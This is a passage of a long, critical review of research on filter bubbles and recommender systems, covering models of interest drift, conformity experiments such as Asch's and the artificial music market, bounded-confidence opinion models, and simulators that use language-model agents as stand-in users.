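When interest is at zero, its rises and falls cancel out. Above zero, clicks outnumber refusals, so interest tends to grow, which makes the next click more likely. Below zero, interest tends to fall. A slight initial like or dislike can therefore become a strong one.

Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began, and they prove two results for an item that the system keeps showing. The first is that, under very mild conditions, interest will at some point pass any given limit, though it may come back. This need not be alarming, because the running score of a coin-tossing game does the same. The second result requires stronger conditions. If each step has a maximum size, and strong likes and dislikes both keep getting pushed outwards by at least some fixed amount, interest will eventually pass any limit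 in one direction or the other and stay beyond it.

The condition is easier to see in a simpler version without chance. Suppose each showing multiplies interest by 1 + *k*. After 20 showings, an interest of 1 grows to 6.7 if *k* is 0.1 and shrinks to 0.12 if *k* is −0.1. The outcome depends on whether having some of a thing makes a person want more of it or less. Both are common, as when people get drawn deeper into chess or get tired of a song.

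In their main simulation, Jiang and colleagues draw δ for each item at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so a click lowers interest in about half the items. The average push on those items is back towards zero, and the second theorem does not apply to them. The conclusion that interest runs to infinity follows only for the items with a positive δ, but Jiang and colleagues state it for every item.

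The simulated recommender showed five of its 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Users' interests moved away from their starting point fastest when the system had advance information on how strongly clicks would reinforce interest in each item, and second fastest when it had information on the user's current interests. Drift was slower under Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard learning methods that estimate click rates from past results while still testing items whose rates are uncertain. Drift was slowest, though still present, under random selection. Under every system except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five.

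Jiang and colleagues conclude that a recommender can only speed up or slow down a process that depends on the user, but the difference in speed can be large. Under their rule, an item with a δ of 0.01 must be shown about 280 times to raise a user's interest from 1 to 3. A system that shows it at every step takes about 280 steps. A random system shows it about once in 20 steps, so it needs about 5,600 steps, which is longer than the whole simulation.

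In some of their experiments, the recommender affected whether the drift continued as well as its speed. A system doesn't have to show any single item often when new items keep arriving. When the pool grew from 100 items to 600 over 10,000 steps, the drift stopped under random selection and almost stopped under UCB, which shows every new item at least once. Under Thompson sampling, this took a pool that grew to about 50,000 items. The two systems with inside knowledge of the user kept pushing interests outwards at every growth rate tested.

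The authors therefore recommend continuous random exploration and a steadily growing pool of items. But when they added randomness to the system that knew the user's current interests, the drift got faster at first, because the system found items that clicks reinforced more strongly. Only larger amounts slowed it. The advice to keep adding items also depends on treating each item as independent of the rest. A video platform adds clips every second but seldom a new subject, and if each new chess clip reinforces the same interest in chess, a growing pool will do little to slow the drift. The authors list this independence assumption as a limitation, along with the fact that nobody can observe interest directly.

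### Staying close to the familiar

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, keep tastes fixed and make users uncertain instead. Their users find out how much they enjoy an item only by trying it, and most of them dislike risk. Before trying an item, a user values it at

value = mean − (γ / 2) × variance,

where the mean is the enjoyment they expect, the variance measures how unsure they are, and γ sets how much they dislike being unsure. When γ is 1, the user subtracts half the variance. Suppose such a user is choosing between a film much like their favourites and one from an unfamiliar genre:

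| Item | Mean | Variance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar film | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Distant film | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Distant film, after a recommendation removes the doubt | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Without a recommendation, the user picks the familiar film, although they expect to enjoy the distant one more. The recommendation reverses this choice without changing the user's taste. It does not have to remove all the uncertainty, because the user chooses the distant film once its variance is below 0.6. A less risk-averse user, with γ below 0.5, would have chosen the distant film without a recommendation.

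People are less uncertain about familiar items because trying one item teaches them about similar ones. Aridor and colleagues place the items on a ring and assume that a user will find closer items more alike. Their example has four items, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours. A user tries one and gets an enjoyment of 0.5. They now expect 0.25 from each neighbour and 0.125 from the item opposite. The variance falls to 0.75 for the neighbours but only to about 0.94 for the opposite item, so the neighbours have both higher expected enjoyment and lower uncertainty.

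If the first item disappoints, with an enjoyment of −0.5, the user expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from the item opposite. The opposite item now has the higher expected enjoyment but remains more uncertain. A user with γ above 4/3 still picks a neighbour, returning to a part of the range they have just disliked because they are more certain what to expect there.

In the full simulation, each user picks 20 of 200 items. The authors ran it with many combinations of settings, under three conditions. In the first, users get no recommendations. In the second, a recommender combines how much people in general value each item with what the user already believes, but it has no information about the user's personal quirks. In the third, an "oracle" with complete information recommends the items each user will like best.

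Without recommendations, users' consecutive choices tended to get closer together on the ring over time. The effect was stronger when neighbouring items were more alike and when users were more cautious. Recommendations weakened it, and users with the oracle ranged more widely still. When neighbouring items had nothing in common, the three conditions gave the same result, because users learned nothing about the next item from trying one.

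Recommendation also made users more alike. In the simulation by Aridor and colleagues, Jaccard similarity between users was lowest without recommendations and highest with them, with the oracle in between. Users without recommendations settle in different parts of the ring, depending on early beliefs and luck, while the recommender points everyone to the same widely valued items. Some of this similarity is useful, since the oracle also produces it, but ordinary recommendation produces more. Chaney and colleagues attributed excess similarity to retraining on the system's own output, but the recommender in Aridor and colleagues' simulation never retrains, so shared information is enough to produce it.

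In this model, a narrow range can be a sign of satisfaction. Among users who did not mind risk and got no recommendations, those who consumed the most varied items were on average less satisfied. A user who likes the first few items sticks with similar ones, while one who keeps being disappointed keeps trying different ones. Among cautious users with recommendations, however, more variety went with more enjoyment.

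The favourable result for recommendation depends on an honest recommender that has exact information about how much people in general value each item and what each user believes, and that is not designed to keep people watching. The authors describe how a real system can fall short of this. Someone who loved *John Wick* can already guess that they will like the sequel, so a system that recommends it scores well on accuracy but gives them no new information. The simulated users are also less curious than many people. They always take the item that looks best at that moment and never try something just to find out whether they like it, which makes them more likely to narrow their choices without recommendations.

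The two explanations imply different effects from a better-informed recommender. In Jiang and colleagues' model, recommenders with the most accurate information about a user's tastes push interests to extremes fastest, because each well-chosen item strengthens the taste it appeals to. Aridor and colleagues' model implies that the best-informed recommender widens a user's range most, because users had kept to a narrow range for lack of information about other items. To counter narrowing, a platform would add randomness and new material if the first model is right, and better information about unfamiliar items if the second is. Choosing between them requires data on what people believe about things they have not tried, which platforms seldom collect.

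Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, collected such data on MovieLens. They randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated highest for each user into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group, and it asked users what they expected of some of them. It asked the same about some films in the second group, which drew users' attention to those films without recommending them. It did neither for the third group. The experiment followed more than 1,000 users for six months.

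Users watched 1.2 per cent of the films in the control group. Attention alone raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation raised it by 1.8. People were also more likely to watch a film when they expected it to be good and felt sure of that, as the formula for value implies. When they had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations towards the site's predicted rating. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, a later version of the study by Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, also reports that information had more influence than attention.

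These results support the model's account of how people choose. The experiment also found signs that watching one film changes what people expect of similar films, which is the step in the model that leads users to narrow their own choices. Recommending a film had no such effect. However, the reported results do not show whether anyone's range widened or narrowed. MovieLens is also a non-commercial site that does not show films, and its users have more reason to trust its ratings than viewers have to trust a feed that earns money from their attention.

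### Echo chambers with no algorithm

Both explanations concern one person choosing items. *The Triple-Filter Bubble* (Geschke, Lorenz and Holtz, 2019) applies the same idea to opinions and groups. It distinguishes three filters through which information passes. The individual filter is a person's tendency to accept what fits their views, the social filter is their circle of friends, and the technological filter is a recommender.

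The model places people and pieces of information on a map of attitudes. Each person remembers a limited number of pieces, and their own position is the average of the ones they remember. When a new piece arrives at distance *d* from their position, they accept it with probability

*D*^*s* / (*D*^*s* + *d*^*s*).

*D* is the distance at which a person is equally likely to accept or reject a piece, and *s* sets how sharply the probability of acceptance falls around that distance. If *D* is 0.3 and *s* is 20, a person almost always accepts a piece at distance 0.2 but accepts one at distance 0.4 only about three times in a thousand.

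The twelve scenarios combine four ways of receiving information with three kinds of social interaction. Information can reach each person separately and at random, or reach everyone at once, as in a national broadcast. A recommender can also pick pieces close to each person's views, or distant ones to challenge them. People either share nothing, share with a fixed set of friends, or share and also replace friends over time.

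With no recommender and no sharing, the population split into separate clusters when everyone received the same information. People near a given piece of information accepted it and moved towards it, which brought them closer to one another, while people further away rejected it. Adding social and technological filters made the clusters more distinct and reduced the links between them. Broadcasting partly explains the clustering, because it gives people a common point to move towards.

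Geschke, Lorenz and Holtz call these clusters of people with similar attitudes echo chambers, but the term fits only loosely in the scenarios without sharing, where nobody hears from anybody else. The clusters depend heavily on the acceptance rule, which assumes that people almost never take in anything far from their views. Like Schelling's model of neighbourhoods, this model shows that a personal bias is enough to divide a population, but not how strong that bias is in real people.

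Such a bias is not necessary for echo chambers to form. Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018), in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, simulated people who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Echo chambers still formed, and they were more likely in larger networks. When the researchers broadcast truthful information to everyone, echo chambers became less common but did not disappear. Because the structure of the network can produce the same pattern, this result weakens the claim that the cause lies in people's minds, but it does not support blaming the recommender either.

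### Bruns's case against the metaphors

The media researcher Axel Bruns goes further and argues that people should stop talking about filter bubbles altogether. In *Filter bubble*, Bruns (2019) objects that neither Pariser nor Sunstein defined their terms clearly, which makes studies hard to compare. He also considers the metaphors far too strong. To be sealed off from other views, people would have to avoid everyone who disagrees with them as well as seek out the like-minded, and he finds little evidence of such avoidance, though plenty that people seek out the like-minded.

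Bruns argues that most people join social media for family, work and hobbies, and that those contacts hold mixed opinions. He cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23 per cent of Facebook users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. Committed partisans often follow the other side closely. Bruns cites the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011), who found that readers of white supremacist sites were more likely than ordinary news readers to visit the *New York Times*. They have seen the opposing view and rejected it. He concludes that the filter that matters is "in our heads", and that talk of bubbles resembles earlier moral panics about new media. Such talk also suits politicians and journalists, who can blame an algorithm for their lost audiences instead of asking what they did wrong.

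The complaint about definitions is fair, and people who read widely but remain hostile are a problem for the idea that a more varied feed reduces hostility. But Bruns defines a filter bubble as a group of people who choose to communicate mainly with each other, which leaves out personalisation. We can therefore learn little about whether ranking narrows a feed from evidence that few people meet this definition. Total isolation is also a demanding test, because a feed could lose half its variety and still include some of everything.

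A ranking algorithm can amplify a preference the user already has, even if the user still sees opposing views. Bruns quotes Pariser's claim that Facebook's ranking will "tend to amplify" the news that a user's political friends favour, and asks how an algorithm could pick out those friends in a mixed network. The algorithm needs no data on anyone's politics, because it can rank posts using clicks alone. Suppose 30 per cent of the posts from a user's friends agree with the user, who is twice as likely to click on those as on the rest. With no ranking, 46 per cent of the user's clicks go to agreeable posts. If the platform then shows each kind of post in proportion to those clicks, agreeable posts make up 46 per cent of the feed and receive 63 per cent of the user's next clicks. The user's preference accounts for the rise from 30 to 46 per cent, and the ranking for the rise from 46 to 63.

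Simulations of opinion give a similar result. In *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system* (2024), confirmation bias alone polarised a simulated population, and it became polarised faster and more intensely when an algorithm or a like-minded network showed people more of what they already believed. In *Filter Bubble*, a later book chapter, Bruns still calls it "wholly wrong" to blame recommendation algorithms for the fragmentation of society, but he grants that platforms' algorithms can enable and even amplify what partisan groups do.

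## The view that people follow one another

In most of the models described so far, users never see what other users chose. Real platforms show this through view counts, likes, star ratings and bestseller lists. If people follow these signals, their choices can converge without any personalisation or change in taste. It also becomes harder for a recommender to infer users' tastes from their clicks, because some clicks reflect what was popular more than what the user liked.

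### Why people go along with others

The best-known evidence comes from psychology experiments of the 1950s. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Solomon Asch (1955) describes asking groups of seven to nine male students to say aloud, one by one, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one student in each group was a real subject. The others had agreed beforehand to give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. People who judge such lines without pressure make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time, but the 123 real subjects sided with the majority in 36.8 per cent of the rounds with a wrong majority.

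About a quarter of Asch's subjects never gave in to the majority, and some gave in nearly every time. A single opponent had little effect, while three had almost as much effect as fifteen. When one partner gave the right answers, subjects made about a quarter as many errors. The critique *Manufacturing Pessimism* objects that psychologists usually present Asch's work as a plain demonstration of conformity, although most of the answers were independent.

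The effect has replicated well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent, or 25 per cent when correct answers earned money. On political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, they report a conformity rate of 38 per cent. They also cite an earlier analysis of 44 close replications, in which the average error rate was 25 per cent, so Asch's figure is relatively high.

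People may follow others because they think the others probably know better, or because they want to be accepted. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, called the first informational influence and the second normative influence. They tested 101 students on variations of Asch's task, with 24 rounds in which the others gave a wrong answer. Some students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, so that they would be anonymous. Some of these students also heard that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. Other students had to write down and sign their own answer before learning what the rest had said.

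| Condition | Average number of errors that followed the majority |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Face to face, after signing an answer | 2.52 |
| Anonymous, after signing an answer | 1.38 |

Anonymity removed much of the reason to seek approval, yet students still made about six errors, compared with less than one for people judging alone. Deutsch and Gerard attribute the remaining errors to informational influence. This probably overstates that influence, because some students did not realise that the others could not identify their answers. The prize gave everyone a reason to be accurate, but it also made strangers into a team, and errors doubled. Seven of the 15 students in that condition said they had felt an obligation to the others.

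Someone choosing a video alone at home is closest to the anonymous condition. Nobody will disapprove of the choice, but a high view count may still look like evidence that the video is good. Public likes and comments under a real name allow more normative influence. A person who wants approval may say one thing and believe another, as Deutsch and Gerard point out, whereas someone who takes the majority as evidence may change their mind.

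### Eight versions of one music market

It is hard to tell from sales data whether a hit succeeded because people liked it or because they copied one another, since the market runs only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a market several times, using a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. The two experiments had 14,341 participants, mostly American teenagers and young adults.

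In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned about a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. People in a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and nobody saw the counts from another world.

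In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that people who saw the download counts had about a 20 per cent chance of playing the most downloaded song and about a 7 per cent chance of playing one of average popularity. The Gini coefficient of downloads ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds, and downloads were more unequal in every world than in the independent group.

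The second experiment listed the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. The chance of playing the leading song rose to almost 50 per cent, and the Gini coefficients rose to between 0.45 and 0.56, compared with 0.19 in the independent group. Salganik and colleagues treat the sorted list as a stronger social signal. But people tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, even when they don't know why it is there, which is why Chaney and colleagues gave their simulated users a preference for high positions. The first experiment is therefore cleaner evidence of conformity, since the second measures the combined effect of conformity and a simple popularity recommender.

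The worlds also produced different hits. The researchers measured this as the average gap between a song's market share in one world and its share in another. The gap was larger between the worlds than between random halves of the independent group, where any difference was due to chance. Songs that did best in the independent group never did very badly elsewhere, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The 2006 paper concludes that outcomes become less predictable as social influence gets stronger. This finding is less secure than the one on inequality, because although unpredictability rose by about 50 per cent from the first experiment to the second, Salganik and Watts later noted that the rise was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

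They also repeated the sorted version with 2,930 people who were older, more often male and from more countries. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but the order of the songs changed. An acoustic ballad called "Life's Mystery" had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Conformity made the market unequal in both populations, but taste still affected which songs benefited.

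*Leading the Herd Astray*, a further experiment with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity figures and showed visitors the false ones. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Salganik and Watts give two reasons why people follow download counts. There are far too many songs to try, so people use popularity as a rough guide to quality. Knowing the same songs as their friends also gives them something to talk about. The second reason hardly applied on this site, where visitors could not share opinions. Salganik and colleagues therefore expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and critics. However, their visitors knew nothing about the bands and had little to go on besides the download counts. *Culling the herd* (2016), an experiment on a video-on-demand service, offers the tentative explanation that ratings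 are more resistant to herding when people can learn about a product's quality elsewhere.

### The effect of one random vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of a single vote, rather than a total of many people's choices like the download count in the music market. The five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. The researchers gave some new comments an up-vote, others a down-vote and the rest no vote. They chose at random, so the groups did not differ in quality.

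The first person to see a comment was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up if it already had the artificial up-vote. Later voters did not correct the difference, and these comments ended with ratings 25 per cent higher on average. Artificial down-votes attracted some further down-votes, but other users responded by voting the comments up, and the two reactions cancelled out.

An early up-vote might change people's minds, or it might only draw in people who were going to vote up anyway. The researchers were able to follow the same users over time and compare how they voted. Taylor (2013), summarizing the study in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the artificial votes led more people to vote but did not attract any particular type of voter, and that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions. A comment's position probably played little part. According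 to *Meta*, a forum post about the study, the site did not sort comments by popularity, so an up-vote did not move a comment to a better place.

MIT News reports that the herding occurred in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun". Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music market, asked whether the generally positive response was specific to this site.

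A similar experiment on Reddit produced partly different results. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) took 93,019 posts and a similar number of comments, left about a third of each alone, and gave the rest a random up-vote or down-vote. An up-vote raised a post's final score by 11 per cent on average but had no clear effect on comments. A down-vote lowered the scores of posts by 5 per cent and those of comments by 37 per cent, so Reddit users did not correct negative votes as users of the other site had. Reddit ranks posts and comments partly by score, so each artificial vote also changed how many people saw the item. The difference between the two studies may therefore come from the ranking system as well as the users.

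### Taste and popularity in the same click

The conformity found in these experiments is a problem for a recommender that learns from clicks and ratings. *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two people who buy the same bestselling bicycle. A keen cyclist buys it for its particular tyres, and an office worker buys it because it sells well. The shop records two identical purchases. If it treats both as evidence of taste, it will start offering cycling gear to the office worker.

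A common remedy is to give popular items less weight in training, by the same amount for every user. Zheng and colleagues object that people differ in how much they conform, and that one person may follow the crowd on films but not on bicycles. Their method, called DICE, gives every user and every item two lists of numbers instead of the usual one. One pair of lists produces an interest score and the other a conformity score, and the prediction is their sum:

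score = interest + conformity.

The data contain only clicks, which depend on the sum of a user's interest in an item and the effect of its popularity, and many pairs of numbers give the same sum. DICE addresses this by comparing an item the user chose with one they did not. Suppose popularity adds 0.6 to a hit film's score and 0.1 to an obscure film's. If the user chooses the obscure film, its total score must be higher, so their interest in it must exceed their interest in the hit by more than 0.5. If they choose the hit, we learn much less, because they might still have preferred the obscure film by almost 0.5.

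DICE therefore trains the interest lists only on cases where the user passed over a more popular item. It trains the conformity lists on both kinds of case and assumes in each that the more popular item has the higher conformity score. Early in training, it uses only pairs with a large gap in popularity, where these assumptions are most likely to hold. An extra training term keeps the two sets of lists from becoming alike.

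Zheng and colleagues tested DICE on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, counting only five-star ratings as choices. They selected the test data so that popular films appeared less often than in the training data, roughly as if users had come across films at random. On MovieLens, the top 20 recommendations from ordinary matrix factorisation contained 12.9 per cent of the test films that a user had chosen. The best existing correction raised this to 14.1 per cent, and DICE raised it to 16.3 per cent. DICE also did better than the other methods on Netflix, so it helps when popularity becomes a less useful guide to what users choose.

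It is unclear whether DICE isolates conformity, because nobody knows the true values of interest and conformity for these users. DICE uses a film's number of ratings as a stand-in for social influence, but a film can be popular because it is good. In the music market, songs that did well among people who saw no counts also tended to do well among people who saw them. DICE attributes much of this kind of shared liking to conformity. When Zheng and colleagues made recommendations from the interest lists alone, the recommended films had almost no overlap with a list of the most popular ones. They take this as a sign that DICE separated interest from conformity, but it could also mean that DICE removed some genuine interest in popular films.

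The method also assumes that a user who did not choose a film had considered it. Many users had probably never come across it, in which case the comparison is not evidence about their interest. The ratings also don't show whether a user knew how popular a film was, so the "conformity" score may partly measure which films people had heard of. The assumption that popularity always attracts users is false for those who deliberately avoid hits. *Disentangled Causal Embedding With Contrastive Learning For Recommender System* (2023), a later paper based on the same idea, lists quality and category among the causes of a click but still models only interest and conformity. A platform could measure conformity more directly by hiding its counts from randomly chosen users, as the music market did.

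### When people listen only to those close to them

Conformity in these experiments pulls everyone towards the majority. If that were the only influence, people who kept influencing one another would eventually agree. Bounded-confidence models explain how disagreement can survive by assuming that people influence each other only if their opinions are already close. According to *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007), Krause and Hegselmann proposed such models in 2000, as did a group led by Deffuant, working independently.

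In Deffuant's version, each person's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and two people chosen at random meet at each step. If their opinions, *x* and *y*, differ by less than a threshold ε, each moves part of the way towards the other:

new *x* = *x* + μ(*y* − *x*)

new *y* = *y* + μ(*x* − *y*).

If two people's opinions differ by more than the threshold, neither person moves. Otherwise, they move closer together by an amount that depends on μ, and when μ is 0.5 they both end up at the midpoint. With that value and a threshold of 0.2, people at 0.30 and 0.45 both move to 0.375, while people at 0.30 and 0.60 stay where they are.

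A third person can connect two people who would otherwise ignore each other, but only if the threshold is large enough. Suppose three people hold opinions at 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.2, a meeting between the first two moves both to 0.375. They are now 0.225 away from the third person, who is permanently cut off. If the second and third people had met first, the person at 0.30 would have been cut off instead. With a threshold of 0.25, people 0.225 apart can still influence each other, and all three end up at 0.45.

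The same thing happens in larger populations. *Hierarchical Consensus Formation Reduces the Influence of Opinion Bias* (2012) reports that when opinions start out evenly spread, about 1/(2ε) clusters remain. Roughly, this is because each cluster absorbs people up to ε away on either side, so clusters end up about 2ε apart. A threshold of 0.1 leaves about five clusters, and one of 0.05 about ten. *Persuasion dynamics* reports a single large cluster, at the average of the starting opinions, when the threshold is above 0.3. Everyone in these populations conforms by the same rule, and only the threshold determines whether they end up in agreement or in separate camps.

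Small details of the rule can matter as much as the threshold. *Bounded Confidence Opinion Dynamics in a Social Network of Bayesian Decision Makers* (2013) describes Krause and Hegselmann's version, in which everyone moves at the same time to the average of all opinions within the threshold, including their own. With a threshold of 0.2, the three people at 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 move to 0.375, 0.45 and 0.525. All of them are now within 0.2 of one another, so at the next step they agree on 0.45, whereas with the same threshold they split up when they meet in pairs.

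The experiments give these models only partial support. Some evidence fits the idea that people listen more to those who resemble them. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a study by Ušto and colleagues in which students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more to a majority from their own group. A sharp threshold is harder to defend. Asch made the majority's error increasingly large in the hope of finding a point at which every subject would reject it, but some still went along even when the lines differed by seven inches. Those subjects also had to answer in public, so their answers may not reflect what they believed, whereas bounded-confidence models assume that opinions themselves change. Since 2023, researchers have also looked for conformity among language-model agents, for example in the RecAgent simulator.

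### Alike everywhere, or alike within groups

A recommender can have the same effect as a narrow threshold. Suppose the three people above would listen to anyone within 0.25, but their feeds show them only posts from people within 0.2. After the first two compromise, the third disappears from their feeds, and the group splits just as it did when they were less tolerant.

Groups can also diverge without personalisation. Everyone in a given world of the music market saw the same songs and download counts, and participants were assigned to worlds at random, so taste did not differ systematically between worlds. Yet downloads in each world became more concentrated, partly on different songs. Someone who compared two of these worlds without knowing how they had formed might wrongly conclude that their members had different tastes, or that an algorithm had put them in separate filter bubbles.

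The effect of following others depends on whose choices people see. A platform-wide view count draws everyone towards the same items. This raises between-user similarity and can work against a filter bubble, because a person whose feed is all football may click on a cooking clip that millions have watched. The recommender may then treat the click as a sign of taste and add more cooking clips, which widens the feed further. If the platform instead shows what a user's friends or similar users chose, members of each group become more alike while the groups become more different from one another. Personalisation reinforces this when it has already grouped people by taste.

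Switching off personalisation for randomly chosen users would test the influence of personalisation, but not of conformity. A platform could test conformity by independently hiding popularity counts from a random half of its users. If groups moved closer together only when the counts were hidden, conformity would be the more likely cause of their separation. The two influences could also depend on each other, in which case removing either one would bring the groups closer.

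## The view that language-model agents can stand in for users

Most of the simulated users described so far follow a short rule, such as choosing the item with the highest value. Since 2023, some researchers have had a large language model make these decisions instead. The model is trained on vast numbers of reviews, conversations and complaints, so it may be able to imitate how people choose without researchers having to write a rule.

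Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this case for RecAgent, their simulator of film viewers, in *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents*. They argue that the simple formulas in older simulators are far from how people make decisions. These simulators also need records of real behaviour to start from, though researchers build simulators largely because such records are hard to get. And most cover only one setting, whereas people watch a film, talk about it with friends and then look for another. In their view, a language model can simulate all of these activities because text can describe them.

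Language-model agents can do much that earlier simulated users could not, but they are harder to interpret. Schelling's model of neighbourhoods left out almost everything but one preference, whereas a language model was trained on text that includes opinions about famous films and probably articles about filter bubbles. When its agents narrow their choices, researchers can't find the cause by reading a rule, so they have to compare runs that differ in one respect.

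### Building a user out of text

A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a language model and acts on the reply. In RecAgent, the text starts with a profile, such as that of David Miller, a 39-year-old writer who is fun-loving and patient and likes action, science-fiction and classic films. Researchers can write profiles by hand, generate them with a language model, or base them on a real person's viewing history.

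After each event, the language model then summarizes what happened in a sentence, which the program stores in short-term memory with an importance score. If similar events keep happening, the program moves the memory to long-term storage, along with a general conclusion that the model draws from it. For Miller, one conclusion is that he is curious and seeks out "mind-bending movies". Old and unimportant memories are the most likely to disappear. Before each decision, the program retrieves all the short-term memories and the most relevant long-term ones.

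The text ends with a list of permitted actions. An agent can enter the recommender, go on social media or do nothing. In the recommender it sees five films and can watch one, turn the page, search for a title or leave. On social media it can chat with one friend or post to all of them. If the reply names a film, the program records that the agent watched it, and the recommender later trains on that record.

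The samples in the appendix suggest that the language model's bias towards certain films enters the simulation this way. One agent searches for *Interstellar*, gets five other films, all from 2000 or earlier, and then searches for *Inception*. In other samples, agents keep recommending these two films to each other. This preference probably comes from the model's training text, not from anything the recommender showed them.

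Other researchers have since built larger or more specialised simulators. *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Agent4Rec, which has 1,000 agents with no friends but with "emotional" memories of how satisfied or tired they felt. *SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a short-video app. Yang and colleagues compared generative recommenders with older ones in RecLoop, a simulator from June 2026.

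| Simulator | Language model | Agents | Items offered | How agents can resist the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecAgent | ChatGPT, version not given | 50 in the cocoon experiment | 5 films per page | Turn the page, search, leave, follow a friend's suggestion |
| Agent4Rec | gpt-3.5-turbo | 1,000 | 4 films per page, up to 5 pages | Ignore films, leave |
| SimTok | Not named | 20 | 5 videos per round | Skip or dislike a video |
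| RecLoop | Qwen3-8B | 4,905 and 19,412 | 5 products per cycle | At most, decline all five |

Cost and running time help explain the small populations. Wang and colleagues paid about 25 cents per round for ten agents. With a single connection to the language model, a round took under four minutes for ten agents and almost two hours for a hundred. RecLoop could simulate a much larger population because it used a small open model run on local machines.

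### Picking what a real person picked

To find out whether RecAgent's agents choose as people do, Wang and colleagues took 20 users from MovieLens 1M and hid the last few films each had rated. They based an agent's profile on the earlier films, mixed the hidden ones with others, and had the agent pick as many films as they had hidden. The score is the share of hidden films that the agent found:

|T ∩ S| / |T|,

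where T is the set of hidden films and S the set the agent picked. An agent that finds two out of three scores 0.67. On average, the agents scored about 68 per cent higher than the better of two older simulators and only 8 per cent lower than human selectors.

The human selectors were outsiders trying to pick out the films of anonymous MovieLens users. The agents were therefore nearly as good as a human stranger at guessing someone's taste, which is impressive for a program but is little evidence of how closely they match the person. The sample of twenty users was also small. In a further test, annotators compared five films chosen by an agent with the five the real user went on to watch. They judged the agent's sequence more human in 45 per cent of cases, against 33 per cent for an older simulator.

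Both tests start from a real person's history and cover a short stretch of behaviour, whereas a cocoon forms over many rounds. The evidence on longer runs is less favourable. Three annotators rated the chats and posts of 20 agents for believability on a scale of 1 to 5. Most average scores were above 4 at first, but all had dropped below 4 after 15 rounds, and Wang and colleagues' cocoon experiment runs for 50. They suspect that the agents' memories had filled up and the language model could no longer pick out the relevant information.

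Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents can also turn things down. They showed each of their 1,000 agents 20 items, some of which the corresponding real user had chosen, and varied how many. These are the results for films:

| Films out of 20 that the real user had chosen | Correct decisions | Share of those films the agent picked | Share of the agent's picks that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
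| 10 | 69% | 75% | 69% |
| 5 | 67% | 76% | 46% |
| 2 | 62% | 78% | 21% |

The first two columns of results imply that agents picked about 11 films when ten were suitable and about 9 when only two were suitable. With only two suitable films, an agent that rejected everything would have been right 90 per cent of the time. Some of the apparent mistakes may be films the real user would have enjoyed but never came across, though this can hardly explain seven wrong picks out of nine.

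Zhang and colleagues attribute this tendency to pick a fairly constant number of items to hallucination by the language model. They argue that it matters less in the full simulation, where most recommended films suit the agent. Agents there did respond to the quality of recommendations, watching 31 per cent of randomly chosen films and 50 per cent of those from the best recommender. But a study of narrowing depends on what users do with items that do not suit them. If agents accept too many of these, the recommender treats those choices as evidence of taste, much as it did with the hand-written users who could not refuse.

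Agents also rarely give low ratings. Zhang and colleagues think this is because agents use the language model's prior knowledge of films to avoid bad ones. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern using a similar design and a different model, Qwen2.5-14B. Its agents gave the lowest of five ratings 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for real users, and one of the top two ratings 78 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent. *SimUSER* (2025) reports a closer match to real users when agents can look up their own past ratings. The shortage of low ratings matters for cocoons because negative feedback helped restore variety in the Tsinghua team's model of users and algorithms.

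### How much the feeds narrowed

In RecAgent's cocoon experiment, 50 agents used a matrix-factorisation recommender for 50 rounds and could also search, chat and post. After every round, the recommender trained on the films they had watched, including those they had found by searching. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of the categories recommended to each agent, so their result concerns what agents were shown. Entropy started to decline after about five rounds and ended 8.5 per cent below its peak.

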